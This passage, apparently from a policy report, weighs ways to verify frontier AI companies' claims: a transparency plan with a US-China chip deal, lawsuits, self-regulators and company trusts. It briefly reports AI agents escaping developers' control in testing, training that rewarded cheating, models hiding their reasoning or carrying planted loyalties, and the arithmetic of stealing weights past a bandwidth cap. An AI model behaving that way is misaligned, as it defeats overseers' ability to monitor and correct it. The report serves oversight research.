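| This answer came from the model the evaluator tested | Zero-knowledge proof | Prototypes exist; routine use may follow for a sample of answers |
| This training run stayed below a compute limit | Commitments during training, enclaves | Perhaps later |
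| The company has no undisclosed models | Inspection of chips and records | Needs people |
| The company's monitoring works, and its risk report is candid | Logs, interviews and judgement | Needs people |

Verifying claims about training would be especially valuable, because the public has only Anthropic's word for the compute behind its 2026 models. A zero-knowledge proof of a whole run is currently too expensive, since even a tenfold increase in the cost of a frontier training run would be unaffordable. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a cheaper approach, in which a company saves fingerprints of the weights at intervals during training. An inspector could later pick a few intervals, obtain the data and weights for them, and rerun that part of the training to see whether the results match. The inspector would see trade secrets unless the rerun took place in an enclave. Companies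 can't create trustworthy fingerprints after a run has finished, but they could start saving them now, before anyone has agreed on how to inspect them.

To check the claims in the last two rows, outsiders need the kind of inside access that METR had at Anthropic, but software could reduce how much they have to see. For example, an evaluator who can use a proof to verify which model customers receive doesn't need a copy of the weights for that check, and can spend the time on logs and staff interviews.

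## Publishing nearly all frontier AI research, and what it would cost

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes "total research transparency", under which anyone could read nearly all the code, experiments and documentation behind frontier models. Only the weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret. Companies would disclose far more than they would with cryptographic checks, which let them prove a few facts while hiding everything else.

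The proposal is part of Plan A, a scenario for the years up to 2040 that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that research transparency is the plan's main principle after buying time.

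Unlike many companies that release open weights, Plan A would publish the code and methods used to train a model but keep its weights secret. The group's reason is that removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one from published code.

### The deal between the US and China

If only American companies published their methods, Chinese developers could copy them and give nothing back. Plan A therefore assumes an agreement that neither country can easily cheat on. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. Then they move the chips to licensed data centres that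 both countries can inspect.

The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

Each government could then see what the other was doing. The two would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities, raise it together and ban training methods they considered too dangerous. They would also steer companies towards progress that comes from more compute, which inspectors can check by counting chips, rather than from new ideas, which nobody can take back. If one country broke the agreement, the other could destroy the violator's computing capacity but would lose its own as well.

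The deal requires each government to see the other's research, but it does not require the public to see it. The group wants publication mainly because it expects governments and companies to make better decisions when outsiders can criticise the evidence. It also thinks secrecy makes power easier to abuse. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls transparency the "beating heart" of the plan. But one of the plan's authors wrote that it could also work with weaker transparency, in a comment on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group's reply to a critic at Google DeepMind. A reader can therefore accept the deal even if they reject full publication, though full publication would be much harder to defend without the deal.

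### Data centres and databases

Plan A separates research from inference (running a finished model). Inference data centres would serve customers, accepting any request but sending out only verified answers from approved models. All training and experiments would take place in research data centres, which companies would still own. These would be on shared campuses, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged its work.

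The logs and files from the research centres would go into three databases.

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, models' internal activity, most training data, some training settings | Nobody, including the company's own researchers |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, such as code, prompts and models' written reasoning | Researchers physically inside the security boundary |
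| Transparent public | A record of everything that enters or leaves the research centre | Anyone |

Outsiders could request anything in the transparent internal database, and whatever they received would go into the public database. They could also ask an AI system inside the centre to read the records and write a short report.

Anyone could buy compute in a research data centre and get the same access as the company's own researchers. A university group could run experiments on a partly trained model, retrain it or watch its loss curve during training, all without seeing the weights. But a large experiment on a frontier model could cost millions of dollars, so independent researchers would need public money to run many of them.

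The rules for using finished models would depend on the risk. Models that do AI research would run inside the research centres, under the closest control. Models doing other dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would run in inference centres that logged everything they did. Guards would physically carry those logs to the research centres for safety researchers to study.

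### What a limit of one megabyte a second protects

To stop anyone from stealing model weights, Plan A caps the data leaving a research centre at about one megabyte a second. People would bid for this bandwidth in a continuous auction. The system would copy everything that left into a free public database, so once one person had paid to get a document out, everyone else could get it for free.

At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 11.6 days to send one terabyte of model weights, using the whole channel throughout. Kimi K3, at about 1.4 terabytes, would take 16 days. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could send the one-terabyte file in 80 seconds.

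A thief would therefore have to outbid everyone else for more than a week and disguise the weights as something harmless, since anyone could examine the public copy. Alexander writes that stealing weights over the network would take decades, but stealing a one-terabyte model would take even one decade only if the thief were limited to about 0.3% of the channel. So the protection depends on both the cap and somebody noticing odd traffic.

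The cap does not protect algorithms, and AI Futures Project does not intend it to. A thorough description of a training method might fill 100 kilobytes, which could leave in a tenth of a second. Companies also need a fast connection to send finished models to the inference centres, so a thief might attack that connection or those buildings to steal the weights. Guards would have to search staff for storage devices. Rivals could also train their own models on a model's answers, and *Plan A* suggests further work on better ways to limit what they would gain.

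The cap would also restrict the public. About 86 gigabytes could leave each day, which is enough for code and reports but probably a tiny fraction of the logs that thousands of AI agents would produce. The highest bidders would choose what came out. A company could try to delay the release of an embarrassing log by buying the bandwidth for something else, although it would have to outbid everyone who wanted to see the log. Reserving part of the channel for academics and journalists would reduce this problem.

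### Less open alternatives

The group compares total transparency with three other regimes. For each regime that allows research to continue, it gives a rough guess of how much algorithmic progress would leak. A leak here mainly means that the methods reach a covert project that a government or company is hiding from inspectors.

| Regime | What leaves the research centre | How well the public can judge safety arguments | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
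|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and most training data | Very well | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, finished weights, and researchers who come and go | Depends on the redactions | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished weights only; researchers and auditors stay inside | Not at all | 14% |
| Halt to large-scale research | Nothing, because the research stops | No new arguments to judge | Not applicable |

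The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of very large datasets, which would stay in the opaque database. The authors warn that they are not security experts and would like people who are to make their own forecasts, including how quickly methods would leak.

Filtered transparency is closest to the present system of embedded evaluators, though its auditors would work for two rival governments and see far more. It shares that system's weakness that a small group inside the boundary would have to find every mistake.

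If the guesses are roughly right, filtered transparency protects algorithms much less than its walls and guards suggest, because researchers go home remembering what they learned. Publishing almost everything would raise the leak by only 20 percentage points. To reduce the leak to 14%, guards would have to stop researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside, and the public would then have to trust the people inside.

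The security that AI companies describe on their websites is also far from what this would take. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which the highest levels mean security against a state. In 2024 no company had reached the third level. The AI Futures Project thinks the highest level would be incredibly difficult to reach for algorithmic secrets. If it is right, secrecy would keep research from the public more reliably than from foreign spies.

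A halt to large-scale research would avoid the dilemma, because there would be no new methods to publish or steal. Inspectors would only need to find the chips and confirm that nobody was training models on them. But the group expects such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for.

### What a lead in algorithms is worth

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much a model can do with a given amount of compute. If it doubles, a company needs half the compute to train an equally capable model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it grows about sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold.

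These rates show how much compute a secret method saves. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a company whose methods are t years ahead of a rival's can match the rival's model with 1/g^t of the compute.

| Lead in methods | Extra compute a rival needs at threefold growth | At sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Four months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Six months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
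| One year | 3 times | 6 times |

If a training run costs the leader $500 million, a rival six months behind would have to spend about $1.2 billion to match it, assuming sixfold annual growth. The rival would face the same disadvantage on every later run until it caught up. Giving up that advantage by publishing would be a large commercial loss for the leader, which helps explain Anthropic's redactions in METR's study.

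Most leads at the frontier are probably shorter than a year, though. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other on their capability scale, while the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the ten models were within about four and a half months of each other. Part of that gap would come from differences in compute and data, which would remain even if companies published their algorithms.

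The same arithmetic converts the leak estimates into gains in efficiency. Suppose that legal projects improve their methods sixfold in a year and a covert project does no research of its own. If the covert project picks up 67% of the progress in proportional terms, as under total transparency, its efficiency rises by a factor of 6^0.67, or 3.3. With the 47% leak under filtered transparency, it rises by a factor of 2.3, and with a 14% leak, by a factor of 1.3. Choosing total over filtered transparency would therefore help the covert project about as much as 40% more chips would. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than a comparison between publishing everything and publishing nothing would suggest.

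### Immediate or delayed publication

A government could let companies keep each method secret for a fixed period, say six months from its first use. A rival that relied entirely on publications would then work with methods six months old. It would need about 2.4 times as much compute as the leader, and this handicap would stay constant instead of growing. With immediate publication, the rival would need almost no extra compute once it had adopted the method.

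This comparison assumes that efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, that nobody else discovers or leaks a method during the delay, and that a method works as well for a rival as for its inventor. The last two assumptions are doubtful. Rivals often find similar methods on their own, and some methods depend on a company's own data or hardware. In both cases the company would lose less from immediate publication than estimated.

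If most leads last four or five months, a six-month delay would protect most of what companies now gain from secrecy. But it would also make publication much less useful for oversight. By the time outsiders read about a risky training method, the company could have trained several newer models with it and used them for its own research. Anthropic's charts of its training progress show three unreleased models from a period of about four months.

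To reduce this problem, the company could immediately publish how a new method changes a model's behaviour and how well people can still monitor the model, but wait six months to explain how the method works. This resembles the notices of new capabilities that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed in 2024. Unlike total transparency, this approach could start without China's agreement.

A six-month delay would do little against a covert project with years to work. After ten years, the project would have access to nine and a half years of published methods instead of ten. The delay would also bring back some of the incentive to race, because the first company to find a method would have six months to profit from it. If governments managed to slow algorithmic progress to, say, 1.5-fold a year, six months of progress would be equivalent to only 1.2 times the compute. Companies would then lose little by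 publishing immediately, and the case for any delay would be weak.

### Would more openness lead to better judgement?

Ajeya Cotra's argument for total transparency draws on her experience helping to run METR's early 2026 pilot, whose rules, she says, limited what METR could learn. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance and write questions whose relevance was obvious at a glance. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four participating companies answered that theirs did not. But the rules excluded open questions such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of.

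A footnote in *Total research transparency would be nice* compares this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when they could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised many new considerations.

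This is good evidence that confidentiality made METR's analysis worse, at least for a while, but weaker evidence that publication is necessary. METR might have gained most of the benefit by consulting twenty outside scientists under the same confidentiality agreement.

Cotra also expects publication to make rules easier to enforce. Several companies have said they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, since a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. "Too much" is vague, and several companies have reported doing such training by accident. If the training code were public, researchers at competing companies could object as soon as they saw a violation. They have the expertise and a motive to look, though they also have a motive to exaggerate a competitor's faults.

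The AI Futures Project adds that regulators currently have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Publication would let regulators compare those experts' claims with outside analyses. It would also give alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, access to the newest models and results without joining a frontier company.

### Would companies stop racing?

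The group hopes that companies will compete less to discover powerful new methods if they can't keep them to themselves. Its main example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Neuralese might make models more capable, but people could no longer monitor the models' reasoning by reading it. Each company now has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. With total transparency, a company would see any serious attempt by a competitor and would have to share the benefits of its own attempts.

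The incentive would probably shrink but not disappear. A company that invents a method can use it while others are still adapting it to their systems. Most training data would also stay secret, so companies could compete to have better data instead. The group would partly welcome that, because huge collections of training tasks are harder to copy than a new design. It also asks how governments could encourage methods that work only at large scale, which would help legal projects but not small covert ones.

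Openness may speed up research in other ways. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. If every company had to publish, each might invest less in new methods, but thousands of researchers could build on every result at once. Which effect would be larger is unclear. Transparency alone might therefore not slow research down, so Plan A also needs governments to ban some research directly.

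### Hidden loyalties

A developer could secretly train a model to favour its owner, a political party or a government. Cotra worries about this because governments and armed forces may come to depend on such models. Total transparency would leave a public record of how each model was trained, so a developer who lied about its goals would risk exposure. An American official who ordered a model to be trained with a hidden loyalty would face the same risk, because Chinese monitors would keep records too.

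But most of the training data would be in the opaque database, where only AI systems could read it. A loyalty could be hidden in that data, and the auditing system might miss it. Commenters on the group's reply to Krier disagreed about whether an auditor learns more from a model's code and data or from its weights. One argued that weights will matter more as reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, since the code doesn't show how a model has generalised from its rewards.

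Plan A partly addresses this by letting outsiders run experiments on weights they can't see. These outsiders would have less access than the teams that found the hidden goal in Anthropic's 2025 exercise, but much more than the team that did not find it.

### Lost returns and research that companies might avoid

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that compulsory publication would damage the incentive to invent better algorithms. The AI Futures Project agrees and calls this "a feature, not a bug", because it wants slower algorithmic progress. It also accepts that AI companies' profits would fall dramatically in the short run, though it has not yet modelled by how much.

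The group's answer is incomplete, because some of the lost inventions would make models safer, cheaper or more energy-efficient. Removing the reward for all new methods would discourage these inventions as well as dangerous ones. Public grants or prizes for safety methods could replace part of the lost reward.

Krier also argues that algorithms matter less to the public than they used to, citing Epoch AI's finding that the relative importance of algorithms fell as companies began to use much more compute around 2018. This conflicts with Kaplan's more recent claim that most of the growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Krier's argument also weakens Krier's other objection, because companies would lose less by publishing algorithms that matter less.

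Forced publication could also be expensive for the US government. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Monsanto*, companies would have their strongest claims for compensation over methods they had developed while the law guaranteed secrecy. The government could reduce the compensation it owed by applying the rule only to methods developed after it was announced, but companies would then keep their existing lead for a time.

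The group concedes that total transparency might encourage "safety theatre". A company might avoid potentially embarrassing tests if it had to publish the results, but run them if only auditors would see them. This is a serious problem for laws that make companies publish whatever tests they choose to run. It is less serious under Plan A, because outsiders could buy compute and run the tests themselves. Legally requiring certain tests would also help, though it would not cover dangers that lawmakers had failed to imagine.

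### Covert projects and a broken agreement

If one covert project controlled all of the 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find, legal projects would have about 66 times as much compute. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year and the covert project got every improvement, within 2.3 years it could train a model that had originally needed all the legal chips. With threefold improvement a year, it would take 3.8 years. Legal projects would be further ahead by then, but if that model was dangerous at the start, it would still be dangerous.

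Alexander reports that the group expects a covert project to need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That seems plausible only if governments greatly slow algorithmic progress, as Plan A intends. The group also relies on the shortage of chips to slow the covert project's research. Its best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be about six times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). It admits substantial uncertainty about covert projects and says governments may have to limit total compute if regulating algorithms doesn't work.

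The agreement might also break down. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the authors' own estimate of about a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This is probably the strongest reason against publishing everything. If the agreement collapsed, governments could expel inspectors and take back control of their chips, but nobody could make the published methods secret again.

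Tom Davidson makes a related criticism in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A pauses software progress while companies build up enormous amounts of compute, which he compares to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry tinder. If the agreement failed, that compute could drive a much faster intelligence explosion. Total transparency would make this worse in one respect, because every country would start with nearly the same methods. But no company or government would start with a large secret lead, which might make a sudden seizure of power less likely.

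### Political resistance

Cotra likes total transparency but calls it "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. She notes that the American lead also depends on having more chips, which Plan A would restrict as well. She expects the world will have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors, the kind METR is trying to develop, which she thinks can achieve a lot. But she insists that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI systems. Her job gives her a reason to praise auditing, which makes her doubts about it somewhat more credible.

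Plan A is unlikely to happen even by its writers' individual estimates, which range from 3% to 15%. Mowshowitz collected many responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Boaz Barak did not agree with everything but said he loved the push for transparency and wider distribution, although his employer, OpenAI, would have to publish its methods. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly.

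Others object to the restrictions. Maxwell Tabarrok opposes large sacrifices of property rights without a much clearer picture of the risks and their solutions. Ramez Naam, who favours third-party audits, thinks the restrictions are likely to lead to authoritarianism. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks much of the dispute depends on whether superintelligence is near. He suggests that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more willing to slow down. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because governments and companies have crossed earlier red lines almost without noticing.

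The most detailed criticism is *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, whose author supports open knowledge about how companies train models. It points out that Plan A would let only a small share of the world's AI chips run without keeping records, so governments could read most of what people and businesses ask AI systems to do. Research would become public, but users could also become far more visible to the state. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work if many more chips could run without records.

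The critic also doubts that China would accept such an invasive deal, because it trails the US in AI by perhaps eight months and leads in many other industries. If China caught up, it would have less to gain from American methods, though the US might then have more reason to negotiate.

Even if both countries agreed to publish, they would still have to decide what to do about what they saw. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. Experts around the world notice at once and argue about it in public. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic objects that this settles the dispute by strength rather than by a procedure, and that neither country would accept such exposure without knowing how they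 would settle disputes. The author replies that even case-by-case bargaining with full information would be better than the present situation, and that critics are welcome to propose something better.

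## Who can act on what is disclosed

If companies published nearly all their research, as Plan A proposes, people could see a dangerous training method but would have no power to stop it. Federal officials can restrict a model through export controls, and state attorneys general can seek penalties from companies that break the transparency laws. Several other bodies could also act on what is disclosed.

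| Body | What it can decide | Which secrets it can see | Who chooses its members | How it can be captured or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Orders to change a practice, pay money or hand over documents | Almost anything relevant to a case, under restrictions | California voters elect trial judges, though the governor fills vacancies | A settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out |
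| Planned industry body | Safety standards and who may work as an auditor | Whatever its members share | So far, the companies | It needs its members' money and consent |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who sits on the company's board | Notice of some major decisions | The existing trustees | Large majorities of shareholders can change its powers |
| OpenAI Foundation | Who sits on the company's board; whether to halt a release | Safety documents and the company's board papers | The existing directors | Its wealth depends on the company's value |
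| Citizens' panels | Usually only recommendations | Usually none | Random selection or online recruitment | The sponsor picks the question and the experts |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Such a subpoena lets officials demand records before they decide whether to sue. Alabama had already issued one in August for all potentially relevant documents (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

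Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company had also told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. If that is right, Bonta's office learned through the subpoenas of more than fifty undisclosed incidents, but not what happened in them.

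OpenAI disputes the account given in these allegations. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information.

Bonta relies on two broad laws that long predate the AI industry. One bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Under these laws, he doesn't have to show that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone, which SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would have required.

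California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a violation for every Californian whom OpenAI misled, the total could reach billions of dollars. The court order matters more for safety than the money does, and the documents from the case might too.

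### How a court can see secrets that the public cannot

If the case goes ahead, both sides enter pre-trial disclosure (discovery). Bonta's lawyers can then require OpenAI to produce documents, answer written questions under oath, and make its employees available for questioning under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. The material has to be relevant to the dispute but doesn't have to be usable as evidence at trial. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply, fine it, or in extreme cases treat the disputed facts as proved.

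California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would help conceal fraud or cause injustice. In a 1992 case, a family suing over a fatal crash wanted the formula for Bridgestone/Firestone's rubber. The appeals court said the company must first show that the information is a trade secret. The other side must then show specifically why it needs the secret to prove its case, which the family failed to do. If a party does show this, the company must explain why restrictions on who sees the secret would not protect it well enough.

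OpenAI would probably struggle to withhold its incident logs under this test, because without them the state can hardly prove that monitoring failed. It could more easily withhold a complete description of its reinforcement learning methods, though Bonta could still argue that he needs part of that description to show that OpenAI knew its training rewarded cheating.

When a judge orders a company to hand over secrets, a protective order usually limits who can read them. A typical order lets the parties, their lawyers and their experts read documents marked "confidential", but lets only outside lawyers and approved experts read those marked "attorneys' eyes only". Experts may have to read source code on a computer with no internet connection. Everyone who sees the material can use it only for the case and has to return or destroy it afterwards. A judge can punish violations as contempt of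 court.

The public learns almost nothing about the documents exchanged in a lawsuit until one side relies on them at trial or files them to support an argument about the merits. California presumes that such records are open, and a judge can seal them only after finding that an overriding interest requires secrecy and that no less restrictive measure would protect it. A company's wish to avoid embarrassment is unlikely to meet that test. But the presumption doesn't cover documents filed only to argue about discovery, and most of what the parties exchange never reaches the court file.

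Most civil cases also settle before trial, and the restrictions can remain in force afterwards. During the 1990s, protective orders and confidential settlements kept evidence about failing Firestone tyres from drivers. The company recalled millions of tyres in 2000, and regulators eventually linked them to more than 270 deaths. By contrast, Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry required it to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. Bonta could make publication a condition of any settlement with OpenAI, while exempting weights, training methods and flaws that attackers could still exploit.

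Private lawsuits can also expose information that no transparency law covers. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the board criticising Sam Altman's conduct, and his testimony soon became public. Musk runs a competing AI company, and rivals can use lawsuits to obtain information, which is a good reason for protective orders.

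Courts are slow, mostly act after something has gone wrong, and depend on someone choosing to sue. An attorney general who has to win elections may prefer a quick settlement with a large headline figure to years of argument over logs.

### A self-regulator modelled on Wall Street's

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a faster mechanism modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, but nearly all firms that deal with the public must join by law. FINRA can demand their records, fine them and expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals.

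Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first voluntarily share models with a new U.S.-led watchdog for up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The watchdog would test the models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Formal rules could quickly follow once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis described the watchdog as a public-private partnership or self-regulator under federal oversight, in a passage quoted by the AI and copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

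Thomas (2026) writes in *Lawfare* that he proposed a federally supervised self-regulator in April and that Google adopted the structure in its policy framework in June. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* in Claims Journal.

The White House drafted an executive order but stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and it told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Information*. *The Information*'s *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that in September the three companies were planning to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI "on their own, without government oversight" by early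 2027.

The plan gives the authority four main jobs:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how companies report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments;
- accredit auditors.

The working group had not settled whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be covered at first. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, was listed as a possible leader and Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, as a possible scientific adviser, but the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

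A common body could solve a collective action problem. A company that delays a model for more testing loses customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to test less than it thinks wise. This problem is central to Lawfare's case for a federally supervised self-regulator. The industry also has money and expertise that the government's testing centre lacks. Companies may share secrets more readily with a body they trust, although competition law limits what rivals can tell each other through it.

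The September plan copies FINRA but lacks the features that make it powerful. No public agency would approve the rules, and no law would require a company to join or hand over records, so a company that disliked a finding could leave.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29. It calls for internal controls as well as the independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In a Brookings Institution article, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In another Brookings article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to make laboratories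 decide in the public interest.

His objection is especially strong for disclosure, because whoever sets the scope of an audit also decides which evidence will exist. If the companies' standards don't cover internal models, an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets every standard without having examined its most dangerous system.

In the Roosevelt Institute article *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) allows self-regulators a narrow role but does not think they can replace public oversight. The nuclear industry offers an example of what that role could be. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute that inspects their plants and keeps its reports confidential. Operators take its grades seriously partly because the grades affect their insurance and partly because a public regulator can shut down a plant. AI companies currently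 face neither pressure.

Other critics doubt that the industry can police itself at all. Fortune (2026) quotes the analyst Carmi Levy calling Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of harm. The criticism seems unfair to the July version, which included federal oversight, but it fits the September version better.

Giving the body real power would create a different problem, because American courts let private bodies help with regulation only while public officials keep the final say (Cato Institute, 2026). In 2024, an appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the government had a chance to review the decision. More government supervision would make an AI regulator legally safer, but would bring back some of the delay that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. That delay is probably worth accepting for decisions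 such as stopping a release.

### What company trustees and foundations can do

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body whose job is to put the company's mission above its profits. Information shared with these bodies stays within the company's confidentiality, so sharing it puts almost no trade secrets at risk.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, the trust gradually gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees can't block a model themselves, but the directors they choose can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic must notify the trust before some actions that could significantly change the company. It has not published any rule giving trustees a general right to read safety records, so they may know much less than METR did.

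The trustees do not answer to the public. Anthropic's board chose the first ones, and trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company. Only the company and certain groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. Large enough majorities of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible protection against trustees who behave badly, but investors could also use it against trustees who slow the company down for good reasons.

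The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove all the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings and read the same papers as its directors.

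The foundation is less independent of the company than its powers suggest. When the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the directors choose their own successors. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion, so halting a profitable model would reduce the money it has for charity.

Formal authority may also be of little use without information. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

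Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation answers to the public indirectly, because it is a charity. California's attorney general is "authorized and required" to ensure that a charity uses its assets for their stated purpose, according to a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation. The petitioners objected to a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general and civic leaders, the company dropped that part of the plan. Outsiders therefore changed a major decision at a frontier company through an elected official with legal authority over the charity.

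Any penalty the foundation pays in Bonta's suit would come out of the charitable money he has a duty to protect. A court order to improve monitoring, or to give the safety committee complete incident records, would avoid this problem.

Some people also hold more than one of these positions. Paul Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees. By September 2026, according to 李, he was on the OpenAI Foundation's board, advised the government's testing centre and was a candidate to advise the industry's new authority. He may do all of these jobs well, and he has warned publicly about the danger of AI takeover. But if the same few experts fill most of the positions, the bodies will tend to share blind spots.

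### Whom people trust to oversee AI

Lawfare reported in 2026 that 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if this slows progress. But according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Many people evidently distrust both, so they are unlikely to accept oversight by an industry body or a federal agency alone.

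The problem is worse abroad. A Lawfare discussion of Hassabis's proposal raised the concern that US allies may not accept an industry-funded US body as an international standard-setter. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries supports this concern. Across those countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States.

### Ordinary people as rule-makers

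Some organisations have tried asking members of the public to help write the rules. The results depend heavily on who has to listen.

| Exercise | Participants | Selection | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Online panel matched to the population by age, gender, income and region | An experimental model; Anthropic later adopted one principle |
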